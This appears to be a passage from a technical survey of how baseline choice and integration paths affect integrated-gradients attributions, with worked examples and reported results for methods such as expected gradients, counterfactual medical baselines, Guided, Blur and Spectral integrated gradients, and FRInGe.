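Kapishnikov and colleagues run integrated gradients twice, from a black and from a white baseline, and combine the results. Their reason is a simple identity. For any brightness x between 0 and 1,

|x − 0| + |x − 1| = 1

A dark pixel with a value of 0.1 is 0.1 from the black baseline and 0.9 from the white one, and a mid-grey pixel is 0.5 from each. The two distances add up to 1 for every pixel, so in their view every pixel gets an equal chance of credit. Unlike random noise, the two baselines also give the same map on every run. On the photograph of the beetle, dark and bright pixels both receive credit.

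The identity holds for absolute distances, but the scores are signed. The pixel moves by x from black and by x − 1 from white, so the signed distances add up to 2x − 1. In a linear model, a pixel has the same slope w on both paths, so its two scores add up to w(2x − 1). This sum is 0 for a mid-grey pixel, and it is always twice the score from a single mid-grey baseline, w(x − 0.5). Adding a white baseline to the black one in a linear model therefore means that mid-grey pixels score 0 instead of black ones.

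In a deep network, a mid-grey pixel can keep a score because the two paths run through different images (one a darkened photograph, the other a washed-out one) and the slopes along them usually differ. How much it keeps depends on the network, so equal total distance doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

### How much the choice matters in practice

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tried twelve baselines on two image networks, EVA-02 and ResNet101. Their method is a variant of integrated gradients without the distance factor. At each step along the path, it divides the change in output among all the pixels, with weights that depend on the squares of their slopes, so a black pixel can get credit even when the baseline is black.

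With this variant, the baseline colour hardly affected the main scores. Black, white, a random colour, the mean and the median all had average scores within 4 per cent of one another on insertion and deletion tests. Their overlap with the object's outline varied more, by up to 8.4 per cent. These results fit the idea that the distance factor causes most of the colour bias in ordinary integrated gradients, but they are only suggestive because the variant also differs in other ways.

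Noise baselines were far less predictable:

| Change compared with a black baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise: insertion score | 4.5% higher | 7% lower |
| Uniform noise: overlap with the object | 31% lower | 3% higher, the best of the twelve |
| Gaussian noise: overlap with the object | 76% lower | 2% lower |

A random colour baseline was harmless on EVA-02, but on ResNet101 it made the maps about a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the input. Myana and colleagues conclude that the baseline's effects depend on the model, except that plain colours give closely similar results on most measures. A noise baseline that worked well on one network may therefore work badly on another.

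A study of brain recordings looks more reassuring at first. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained networks to detect major depression from two-second stretches of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. They used 19-channel recordings from 140 adults, half of them patients. According to their methods section, they ran integrated gradients from an all-zeros baseline and from Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. In their results section, however, they call the alternative to zero "subject-specific local baselines", so the exact comparison is a little unclear. The two rankings of the channels agreed well in all five rounds of cross-validation, and Šarčević and Frid call the main patterns "reasonably stable".

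There are good reasons to expect the zero and noise baselines to agree here, even if the choice matters a lot for single predictions. The program had normalised every channel, so zero was also the channel's mean, and the noise was centred on the same value. All channels also had roughly the same spread, so neither baseline gave any channel much of an advantage through the distance factor. Šarčević and Frid then averaged the absolute scores over time, segments and people, which removes much of the variation. Their result supports using either baseline to rank channels across a group of patients, but it provides little evidence about whether switching baselines would change the explanation of one patient's two-second recording.

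Other comparisons found larger effects. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of brain scans, climate data and credit-card records in which different baselines led to different attributions.

### The baseline as a way to state the question

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that dependence on the baseline is not a defect. An explanation of why something happened usually explains why it happened *rather than something else*, and the user specifies that alternative by choosing the baseline. To illustrate this with a climate model, they trained a small network to estimate a year's global mean temperature, averaged over 80 simulations, from a map of that year's surface temperatures in a single simulation. The averaging removes most chance variation and leaves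 the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases. For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C, and they explained this one estimate using four baselines.

| Baseline | Output there | Sum of the scores | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | mid-latitudes, including the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean |
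| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas matter a great deal in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but they do not stand out in explaining why the planet is at 15.4 °C and not at 0 °C, which is naturally explained by the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. The two maps answer different questions, so the difference between them does not make either one wrong.

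A well-chosen baseline can make a low score informative. The simulated 2025 had a strong temperature pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, caused by the El Niño-Southern Oscillation, a natural fluctuation over several years. The 2022 map was very different there, so the distance factor was large. The region still got hardly any credit, so its average slope must have been close to 0. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network has learned to treat the oscillation as chance variation and ignore it. We can't make a similar inference about the black beetle, because its distance factor was 0.

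They also show that the need for a baseline doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. Even in a linear model y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ only relative to a baseline of zero. Relative to another baseline x′, it contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Sarpong and Commey argue that changing the method doesn't avoid this, because every additive attribution method has a reference point, whether or not the user can see it.

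The experiment by Higgs and colleagues gives this view some support. Because the Lorenz equations are known exactly, they could put the system's true derivatives into each method's formula and compare the results with those from the network. Some of the methods have a built-in reference and others use a chosen baseline. The sizes of the network's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the true-derivative scores for the same kind of method, leaving aside one variant, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with those for the other kind. So two methods can disagree strongly while each is close to correct by its own formula. However, Higgs and colleagues did not swap baselines within integrated gradients, so the gap reflects differences in the formulas as well as in the reference points.

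The reply that choosing a baseline means choosing a question works well when the baseline is a state somebody wants to compare with, such as the climate of 1850–1880 or last month's sales. It works less well for an all-zeros baseline in medicine. Those scores correctly explain why this patient is at higher risk than someone with a blood sugar of 0, but no doctor asked for that comparison. The reply also helps only if users have noticed which question the baseline sets, and those who accept a default of zeros often haven't.

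The reply that different baselines answer different questions is harder to defend for image classification. Most people who ask why a network classifies an image as a goldfinch mean "rather than nothing in particular". Black, grey, blurred and noisy images are all attempts to represent that, and the question gives no reason to choose one over another. Myana and colleagues found that on EVA-02, replacing a black baseline with Gaussian noise cut the attribution's overlap with the object by three quarters. The user's question has not changed in any useful sense, so the different answer does look like a defect. Mamalakis and colleagues partly concede this. They say that in classification the classes already supply the contrast, so one baseline should be enough, provided it contains no information and gives every class the same probability.

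### Looking for a neutral baseline

Morasso and colleagues try to define such a baseline for models with two classes. It should lie within the range of the training data and be the closest point to the input on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. Their algorithm looks for boundary points by starting at the input and moving repeatedly towards random examples of whichever class has the lower probability, with smaller steps as the probability gets closer to 0.5. The user then picks the nearest point found.

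The proposal rules out black images and noise as baselines in most cases, and it gives the baseline a clear meaning as the nearest point on the model's decision boundary. But in a linear classifier, it also means that no feature can have a negative score. The shortest path from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the weights, so each feature moves a distance proportional to its weight wᵢ. Its slope is also proportional to wᵢ, which makes its score proportional to wᵢ². Morasso and colleagues want signs to be meaningful, for instance to show whether a larger hippocampus (a brain region that matters in Alzheimer's disease) pushes a prediction towards "healthy". The score can't show that with their baseline, so they advise looking at the average slope and the distance separately.

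They take the mixed signs that come from other baselines to mean that the baseline was badly chosen. That seems too strong, since a feature may differ from its baseline value in a direction that lowers the output, which makes a negative score correct. Their evidence also comes entirely from synthetic data, which consisted of sets with two or three features and simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information.

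The proposal also conflicts with the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to choose a baseline with an output near zero. In a two-class model, a probability near 0 for one class means near certainty about the other, so such a baseline is hardly neutral. A baseline on the decision boundary has an output of 0.5, which leaves only 0.45 of a 0.95 prediction to divide among the features. With 1,000 classes the conflict disappears, because equal probabilities are 0.001 each, which is already close to zero. The two rules differ most in two-class models, which include many medical classifiers.

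## Baselines drawn from data or built for the case

No one has found a baseline that is neutral for every input and every model. Some researchers therefore average over many baselines, and others build one for each input, task or model.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the fixed baseline with a distribution D, from which they draw baselines at random. Their method, expected gradients, gives feature i the score

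EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over baselines x′ from D and positions α between 0 and 1. This equals the average of the integrated gradients scores over all the baselines that D can produce. To estimate it, a program repeats three steps:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from D and a position α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply each feature's slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
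3. Add the result to a running average.

Suppose D gives equal weight to the three baselines in the revenue example, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Integrated gradients gave the price 3, 2 and 6 and the units 3, 3 and 0, so expected gradients gives them 3.67 and 2. The total, 5.67, is the output of 6 minus the average baseline output of 0.33. Completeness therefore becomes

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

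Running integrated gradients once from the average of the three baselines gives slightly different scores, 3.61 and 1.94, because the model isn't linear.

A single draw can be far off. For example, drawing the baseline (1, 1) and α = 0.25 gives scores of 1.5 and 2.5, while the exact scores from that baseline are 2 and 3. The error of random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. For ordinary integrated gradients on a smooth model, doubling the number of steps is enough to halve it. Sturmfels and colleagues also saw expected gradients converge more slowly in their experiments for *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, and they consider it a matter of judgement whether the benefit justifies the slower convergence.

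Slow convergence mattered little for Erion and colleagues' original purpose, which was to steer a network during training by penalising implausible attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. One draw per example was enough, since the errors average out over many training steps. Explaining a single photograph does not benefit from this averaging, so it needs more draws. Erion and colleagues used 100 for their own saliency maps, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500.

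On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients scored better than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures. Most margins were between 1 and 3 per cent, and the measures are all variations on one test that keeps or removes features, so the result is weaker evidence than 17 independent wins would be.

### What each distribution assumes

| Distribution | What stands in for a missing pixel | Relation between pixels |
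|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | any value, all equally likely | independent |
| Gaussian noise around the input | a value near the actual one | independent |
| Training examples | the same pixel in another real image | natural correlations |

Averaging removes the speckles that a single noise image leaves, but it doesn't treat all pixel values alike. In a linear model, the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean of D, so the distribution acts like a single baseline at its mean. Uniform noise therefore gives mid-grey pixels zero attribution in such a model, as black and white baselines do when combined. In a deep network, these pixels may still receive some attribution in either case.

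Using training examples as baselines avoids the false assumption that neighbouring pixels are independent. However, the points between baseline and input are then blends of two unrelated photographs, which the network never saw in training. The mix of examples matters too. If half of a medical training set shows a disease, the average output for that disease will be about 0.5, which leaves as little of the output to explain as a baseline on the decision boundary. Drawing only healthy examples leaves nearly the whole output to explain, but the input is then compared with healthy cases instead of the full training set.

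Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether drawing baselines from a distribution has "simply postponed the problem", and it largely has, since the user now has to choose a distribution instead of a baseline. Even plentiful data may not settle the choice. Higgs and colleagues point out that the neutral state of a system like the weather could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another forecast from the same ensemble (a set of parallel simulations).

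### The connection with SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is an older method for making saliency maps less noisy. It makes several copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise to each and averages their saliency maps. One version, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel value, closely resembles expected gradients with baselines drawn from a Gaussian distribution around the input.

Write the baseline as x′ = x + ε, where ε is the noise. Then x − x′ = −ε, and the point at position α is x + (1 − α)ε. The two methods average these quantities:

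- Expected gradients: −εᵢ × the slope at x + (1 − α)ε
- SmoothGrad: (xᵢ + εᵢ) × the slope at x + ε

(Sturmfels and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which doesn't affect their maps of absolute values.) So expected gradients multiplies the slope by the noise alone, not by the noisy pixel as SmoothGrad does. It also takes slopes all along the line from the noisy image to the clean one, whereas SmoothGrad takes them only at the noisy image.

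The choice of multiplier greatly changes the attributions. In a linear model, the noise averages to 0, so expected gradients gives every pixel 0, while SmoothGrad gives wᵢxᵢ. Completeness requires the zeros, because the noisy copies have the same average output as the clean image. With a deep network, expected gradients has a nonzero total to divide among the pixels only if noise changes the average output.

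Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that independent noise may make SmoothGrad's maps smooth. A network can normally infer a pixel from its neighbours, so it may rely on only one pixel in a group. Independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which may spread the credit more evenly among them.

### Choosing or weighting the comparison

A baseline distribution is easiest to justify when it represents a comparison that someone wants to make. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated particle collisions to distinguish events that produce two hypothetical heavy quarks (the signal) from ten kinds of ordinary event (the background). An all-zeros baseline makes little sense here because some features can't be 0, an angle of 0 is a particular direction, and all zeros generally don't describe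 a physical event.

Bardhan and colleagues drew about 20 background events of each kind, 200 in all, to use as baselines. They ran integrated gradients from each baseline to 5,000 signal events and averaged the scores to rank the features. They made one ranking with equal weights and another weighted by how often each kind of event occurs.

To compare the rankings, they retrained the network on only the top k features of each. For k up to about 15, both background averages gave higher accuracy than the all-zeros baseline, and accuracy levelled off at around 12 features. The frequency weights did slightly better than equal weights and moved the masses of particle jets, which hardly separate signal from background, well down the ranking. These results are good evidence that background baselines find useful features, but weaker evidence about the original network, because a retrained network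 may use the same features differently.

In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to weighting baselines equally because some suit a given image better than others. They use six baselines: black, white, the median colour, the colour of the image's corners and two noise images. For each baseline, they count how many of the highest-scoring pixels they have to mask to halve the model's output. Baselines that require fewer masked pixels get more weight.

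Across seven networks, this improved deletion scores by an average of 27 per cent over equal weights, and overlap with the object by 12 per cent. It also took 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60. The gain in deletion is partly expected, since the weights favour baselines whose maps do well when pixels are masked. The gain in overlap is more independent of how the weights are chosen, although a network may not rely on the object. Masking also requires a fill value, so the user still has to decide what represents a missing pixel.

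### Baselines that contain part of the input

The Shapley value can also average over a distribution of baselines, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines as Random Baseline Shapley. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023), Liu, Chen and colleagues use the Shapley value to build the baselines themselves. They start from a default image, such as all zeros, and restore a random selection of patches to their actual values. They then run integrated gradients from many of these partly restored images to the full input and average the scores. They use patches only to build the baselines, so every pixel still gets its own score.

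For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), this method gives a result halfway between ordinary integrated gradients and the Shapley value. With a default of (0, 0), the possible baselines are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. Integrated gradients from these baselines gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively, for a weighted average of (0.75, 0.25). Ordinary integrated gradients gives (1, 0), and the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5).

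With more patches, the algorithm as printed doesn't match the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives every size of selection the same total weight, but the algorithm picks a size in proportion to the weight of one selection of that size. With 12 patches, about 89 per cent of the baselines would have either no patches restored or all but one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small grid mazes, where they could calculate the Shapley values of an agent's steps. Its rankings matched these values better than rankings from zero, mean or random baselines. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels it scored highest had nearly the same effect as removing those scored highest with zero or mean baselines. The main evidence that it explains images better is therefore that its maps look more plausible, such as one that follows a bird's outline.

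### Counterfactual baselines in medicine

For a medical image, a natural comparison is an image of the same patient without the disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) generate such an image and use it as the baseline. This baseline is a counterfactual, a version of the input changed in ways that lead to a different outcome.

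One of their data sets consists of manometry recordings, which measure pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing. Some disorders appear as missing pressure, so an all-zeros baseline nearly matches the diseased region. The distance factor is close to zero there and suppresses the most important evidence, which is why they wanted an alternative.

Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for a baseline. The classifier should find almost no evidence of the disease in it, it should be a plausible medical image, and it should be close to the input. They produced baselines with two kinds of generator:

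- A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. The program adjusts the patient's code until the classifier is 99 per cent confident that the reconstruction is healthy, or until it has taken 50 steps.
- A diffusion model adds noise to the image and removes it again while steering towards the label "healthy". It does not consult the classifier.

Their first proposition concerns a perfect counterfactual, CF*, which differs from the input x only in the set S of features that cause the prediction. With CF* as the baseline, integrated gradients gives 0 to every feature outside S, because those features don't change and so their distance factor is 0. The scores inside S add up to F(x) − F(CF*).

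The same factor can hide something the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier counts a shadow as a tumour only in scans from one hospital, which it identifies by a mark in the corner. A healthy version of the scan would keep the mark, so the mark would get no credit. The definition of CF* rules this out by requiring the change in output to depend only on S, but this requirement is very hard to verify for a real classifier.

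The second proposition covers imperfect counterfactuals. For any baseline b,

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ (L/2 × ‖x − CF*‖ + G) × ‖b − CF*‖

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change and G limits the size of any slope. Halving the distance from b to CF* halves the largest possible error. This is only an upper limit, so the closer of two baselines can still give the worse map. A ReLU network has no finite L, and even in a smooth network L may be too large for the limit to be useful.

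The experiments used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans with tumours. Experts had outlined the diseased regions, and Geiger and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell outside the outlines.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred input | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 training examples | 83% | 92% | 75% |
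| 50 healthy examples | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Counterfactual, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The best counterfactual had the lowest share on every data set. Healthy examples did hardly better than training examples in general, which suggests that matching the baseline to the individual patient helps. Even so, most of the attribution fell outside the outlines.

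The outlines also mark where experts see disease, which may differ from the regions the classifier uses. Geiger and colleagues restricted a map to the outlined regions, and it did not reliably do well in deletion tests. They conclude that deletion is a poor measure of medical relevance and that the classifier may also use information outside the outlines. If it does, a map that fits the outlines better could be less faithful to the classifier.

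### When a second model supplies the baseline

A generated baseline depends on a second model, whose mistakes can be mistaken for the classifier's reasoning. If the generator alters a healthy rib, the rib can receive attribution, and if it leaves a lesion in place, the lesion receives almost none. The completeness check can't detect either error, because the scores still add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the image and its output for the generated baseline.

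Geiger and colleagues tested how much such errors matter. They inserted a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so the original of each altered scan was an exact counterfactual. The maps gradually got worse as they moved the baseline from the original scan through the generated versions to all zeros. The maps also gradually got worse when they added noise to the generated baselines for real patients, so small errors of these kinds seem to do limited harm. But a generator that makes the same mistake every time, such as always removing a certain structure, could be more misleading than random noise.

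Integrated gradients also filters out some of the generator's errors, because a pixel that the generator changed by accident receives little attribution if the classifier's output hardly depends on it. In the chest X-rays, 97 per cent of the raw difference between input and counterfactual lay outside the outlines, compared with 85 to 88 per cent of the attribution.

The X-rays also show the limits of this protection. Geiger and colleagues measured the distance between groups of images in the classifier's internal representation. Real healthy and diseased X-rays were 414 apart, and the counterfactuals were still 348 to 388 from the healthy ones. For brain scans, the autoencoder reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291. Counterfactuals also had their smallest advantage over the best ordinary baseline on the X-rays, so the generator's quality probably affects the explanation.

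The autoencoder uses the classifier's feedback, so it might also change the classifier's prediction without removing the disease. The diffusion model doesn't use that feedback and still gave comparable results, so this problem is unlikely to explain the overall gain. The diffusion model took 11 to 41 hours to train, compared with about an hour or less for the autoencoder. Once trained, either can generate a counterfactual in a few seconds. Anyone who relies on such a map should also look at the generated image, since some failures, such as a remaining lesion, may be visible there.

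### Maximum-entropy baselines

It is also possible to derive a baseline from the classifier alone. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that a black or blurred image may look empty to people and still carry information for the network. Tan instead searches for the input that leaves the network most undecided, as measured by the entropy of its class probabilities:

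H = −Σ p_c × log p_c

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. The search changes an image step by step to raise the entropy, and the resulting image serves as the baseline for all of that network's predictions.

However, more than one input can give equal class probabilities. For example, a linear two-class model might do so whenever x₁ + x₂ = 1. Integrated gradients then attributes the model's logit at (1, 1) entirely to x₂ if the baseline is (1, 0), and entirely to x₁ if it is (0, 1). Both baselines have maximum entropy, so the explanation can depend on which one the search finds.

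Tan first tested baselines on small artificial tables whose relevant columns were known. The constant baseline with the highest entropy was close to the one that gave the best attributions. On handwritten digits, the maximum-entropy image scored higher than all zeros with one network (0.321 against 0.272) but lower with another (0.511 against 0.531). On a network for small colour photographs, Gaussian noise did best at 0.451, just ahead of maximum entropy at 0.445. These scores come from a deletion test that uses the maximum-entropy image as its fill value, which may favour Tan's baseline.

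Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, also aim for equal probabilities. They start from the actual input and change it in small steps that move the prediction towards that target, instead of fixing an image in advance. Each input therefore gets its own endpoint without a separate generator. Completeness holds relative to the endpoint reached, even if the probabilities there are not quite equal. The method collects gradients along these same steps instead of along the straight line.

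## Changing the path between baseline and input

For a given baseline, completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the path. The straight-line path passes through inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph at 5 per cent of its normal brightness.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* traces some of the speckle in saliency maps to the straight line between baseline and input. The output's rate of change along a path is a sum over all pixels, in which large positive and negative terms can cancel. For one photograph with a black baseline, the output hardly changed after α = 0.3, yet the gradients stayed large up to α = 1. Irrelevant pixels could therefore keep accumulating attribution while the total hardly changed. Gradients at different points on the line were also similar, so a pixel's stray contributions tended to add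 up instead of cancelling.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

An ideal path would minimise the total size of the contributions, Σᵢ ∫ |∂F/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dα| dα. Finding it would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided Integrated Gradients builds an approximation step by step. It starts at the baseline and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, select the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute slopes.
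3. Move only those pixels towards their final values.
4. Multiply each moved pixel's slope by the distance it moved, and add the result to its score.

The path ends when every pixel has its final value. Myana and colleagues describe the rule as steering the path away from high-gradient regions, but it uses only the gradients at the current point, so the path can still enter one.

For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the straight line gives each feature 3, but with very small steps the rule gives all 6 to x₁. Both slopes are 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so both features start to move. x₂ has farther to go and moves faster, which makes the slope of x₁ larger. The rule then moves only x₂ until it reaches 3, and after that x₁ moves with a slope of 3. At (3, 2), x₂ gets all the credit instead. At (2, 2), the tie never breaks, so each feature gets 2. A tiny change in the input can therefore shift all the credit from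 one feature to the other.

Completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry still hold, but linearity fails because the path depends on the model. The rule gives scores of (6, 0) for the model x₁x₂ and (0, 3) for the model x₂, so linearity would require (6, 3) for x₁x₂ + x₂. In that combined model, however, the slope at the baseline is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ moves first and the scores are (0, 9).

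The path can also stray far from the straight line. The user can limit this by making the path pass through evenly spaced points on the line, called anchors. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* measured how well the attribution scores picked out regions that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tests used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and retina images, which were given to a model that detects diabetic eye disease.

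| Method | ImageNet (Inception network) | Retina images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, the method did worse on the retina images than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

Later comparisons are mixed as well. In tests by Myana and colleagues, Guided Integrated Gradients had worse deletion scores than the ordinary method on all six networks, and worse insertion scores on four. It also took about 20 times as long per step, because each point depends on the one before, so the computer can't process them together.

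### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed Blur Integrated Gradients in 2020. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and reduces the blur until the copy is sharp. The blurred copy serves as the baseline, so the user sets the maximum blur, often a width of 35 pixels, instead of choosing a separate baseline.

This differs from running ordinary integrated gradients from the same blurred copy, which fades in the sharp picture and so adds broad shapes and fine detail together. The blur path adds broad shapes first, because blurring removes more contrast from fine detail. A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every λ pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). At a width of 5 pixels, stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 95 per cent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep less than 1 per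 cent. Halfway through the fade, both kinds of stripes have 50 to 55 per cent of their contrast.

A pixel can also brighten and darken again along the path. A small dark spot inside a bright disc starts grey, brightens as the disc comes into focus, and then turns dark. A pixel can therefore get a nonzero score even if its value is the same at both ends, which cannot happen on a straight path. The path depends only on the image, so completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance hold. Symmetry can fail, because two interchangeable pixels with different neighbours may pass through different values between the same start and end.

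In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests, Blur Integrated Gradients had the best insertion and deletion scores among ten established methods. But Martino and Tschiatschek suspect the tests favoured this method, because they also used blur to remove information.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also brings in broad structure before detail, but takes the order from the image itself. (Papers shorten both this method's name and Shapley Integrated Gradients, the method of Liu and colleagues, to SIG.) For each colour channel, the program treats the difference between photograph and baseline as a table of numbers. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into layers σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each the product of one column pattern and one row pattern. The singular value σᵢ gives the layer's size, and σ₁ is the largest.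 In natural photographs, the large layers mostly hold broad shapes and the small ones texture and noise. The path fades in the large layers first:

γ(α) = x′ + Σᵢ φᵢ(α) σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The factor φᵢ rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length ω that starts at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁). With the default ω = 0.4, the largest layer fades in between α = 0 and α = 0.4, and the very smallest between α = 0.6 and α = 1. With ω = 1, all layers fade in together and the method becomes ordinary integrated gradients.

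A picture of four pixels shows what happens on the way. Suppose the baseline is black and three of the pixels are white:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 |

The larger of its two layers is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The bottom-right pixel is black in both the baseline and the picture, but it turns grey in between, so it can get a score. This may partly explain why a black baseline does this method little harm. The top-left pixel becomes brighter than any real pixel can be, so this path also contains inputs unlike the training data.

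Completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance hold, again because the path doesn't depend on the model. The paper also proves that if a reflection or quarter turn of the image never changes the network's output, the saliency map reflects or turns with the image. But the method can violate the symmetry axiom, so the paper's conclusion that it keeps integrated gradients' "full axiomatic guarantees" is too strong. In the example, both top pixels go from 0 to 1. A model that multiplies them treats them identically, so the symmetry axiom requires half the credit for each. With ω = 0.4, the spectral path gives the left one 0.28 and the right one 0.72.

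The paper's main measure is DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. On ImageNet with ResNet18, a fairly small image network, the spectral method had an insertion score of 0.380 and a deletion score of 0.038, for a DiffID of 0.342. Ordinary integrated gradients had a DiffID of 0.159. Across three sets of photographs and three networks, the spectral method had the highest DiffID of ten methods in seven of the nine combinations. It took only 16 per cent longer than ordinary integrated gradients.

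Replacing the layers with a fixed set of wave patterns lowered the average DiffID from 0.405 to 0.273, so going from coarse to fine doesn't explain the whole gain. The method also adds a setting, ω. Scores vary little for ω between 0.3 and 0.5, but on pet photographs with ResNet18, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 cut DiffID from 0.518 to 0.363, below the 0.379 of ordinary integrated gradients. In a small trial on text, the method showed no clear benefit, presumably because the largest layers of a table of word embeddings don't correspond to the broad meaning of a passage.

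### FRInGe

Martino and Tschiatschek's FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients) plans a path to equal class probabilities using the model's predictions instead of pixel values. The square roots of the class probabilities can be treated as coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. The target predictions follow the shortest route along the sphere's surface. With two classes and a starting prediction of 0.99, the halfway target is about 0.82, whereas equal steps in probability would put it at 0.745.

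The program then searches for changes to the image that produce each target in turn. Each step balances progress towards the next target against the size of the change in the prediction and in the pixels, and favours smooth changes over speckled ones. Limits on the step size keep the numerical integration accurate, but they can also end the path before the probabilities are equal.

The dummy axiom and completeness relative to the endpoint both hold. Linearity can fail because the path depends on the model. The smoothing can also break symmetry, since it makes a pixel's route depend on its neighbours.

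FRInGe's best results on six ImageNet networks came on an insertion test that accounts for the size of the scores as well as their order, where it beat ten established methods on five of the networks. On the ordinary insertion test with ResNet-18, it scored 0.492, between integrated gradients at 0.415 and Blur Integrated Gradients at 0.563. A version that needs less computation tracks only the probability of the class being explained and the combined probability of all the others. It did better than the full method on ordinary insertion and deletion on five of the six networks, so the full geometry doesn't seem to help much in ranking pixels. Under small changes to the input, FRInGe's maps were more stable than those of integrated gradients on two networks and less stable on four.

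### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

The method of Myana and colleagues usually keeps the straight line and divides each step's change in output according to the squared slopes. If gᵢ is the slope of feature i at the current point, its share is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

A small τ concentrates the credit on the steepest features, and a large τ spreads it evenly. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000. Of all the ways to divide the credit that give steep features at least a chosen amount of weight, this formula divides it most evenly, as measured by entropy.

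The shares add up to 1 at every step, so completeness holds, as do symmetry and implementation invariance. The dummy axiom fails, because no share is ever 0. For example, a model might compute x₁ − x₂ and ignore a third feature. With a baseline of zeros and the input (2, 1, 5), integrated gradients gives scores of 2, −1 and 0, while the entropy-regularised method with τ = 3 gives 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. The ignored feature gets a positive score, and so does x₂, although it lowered the output. Linearity fails too, since doubling the model's output changes the ignored feature's score from 0.26 to 0.23 instead of doubling it.

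A variant restores the sign of each slope. It improved the maps' overlap with the object on all six networks but worsened their insertion and deletion scores. Its signed shares also no longer add up to 1, so it loses completeness.

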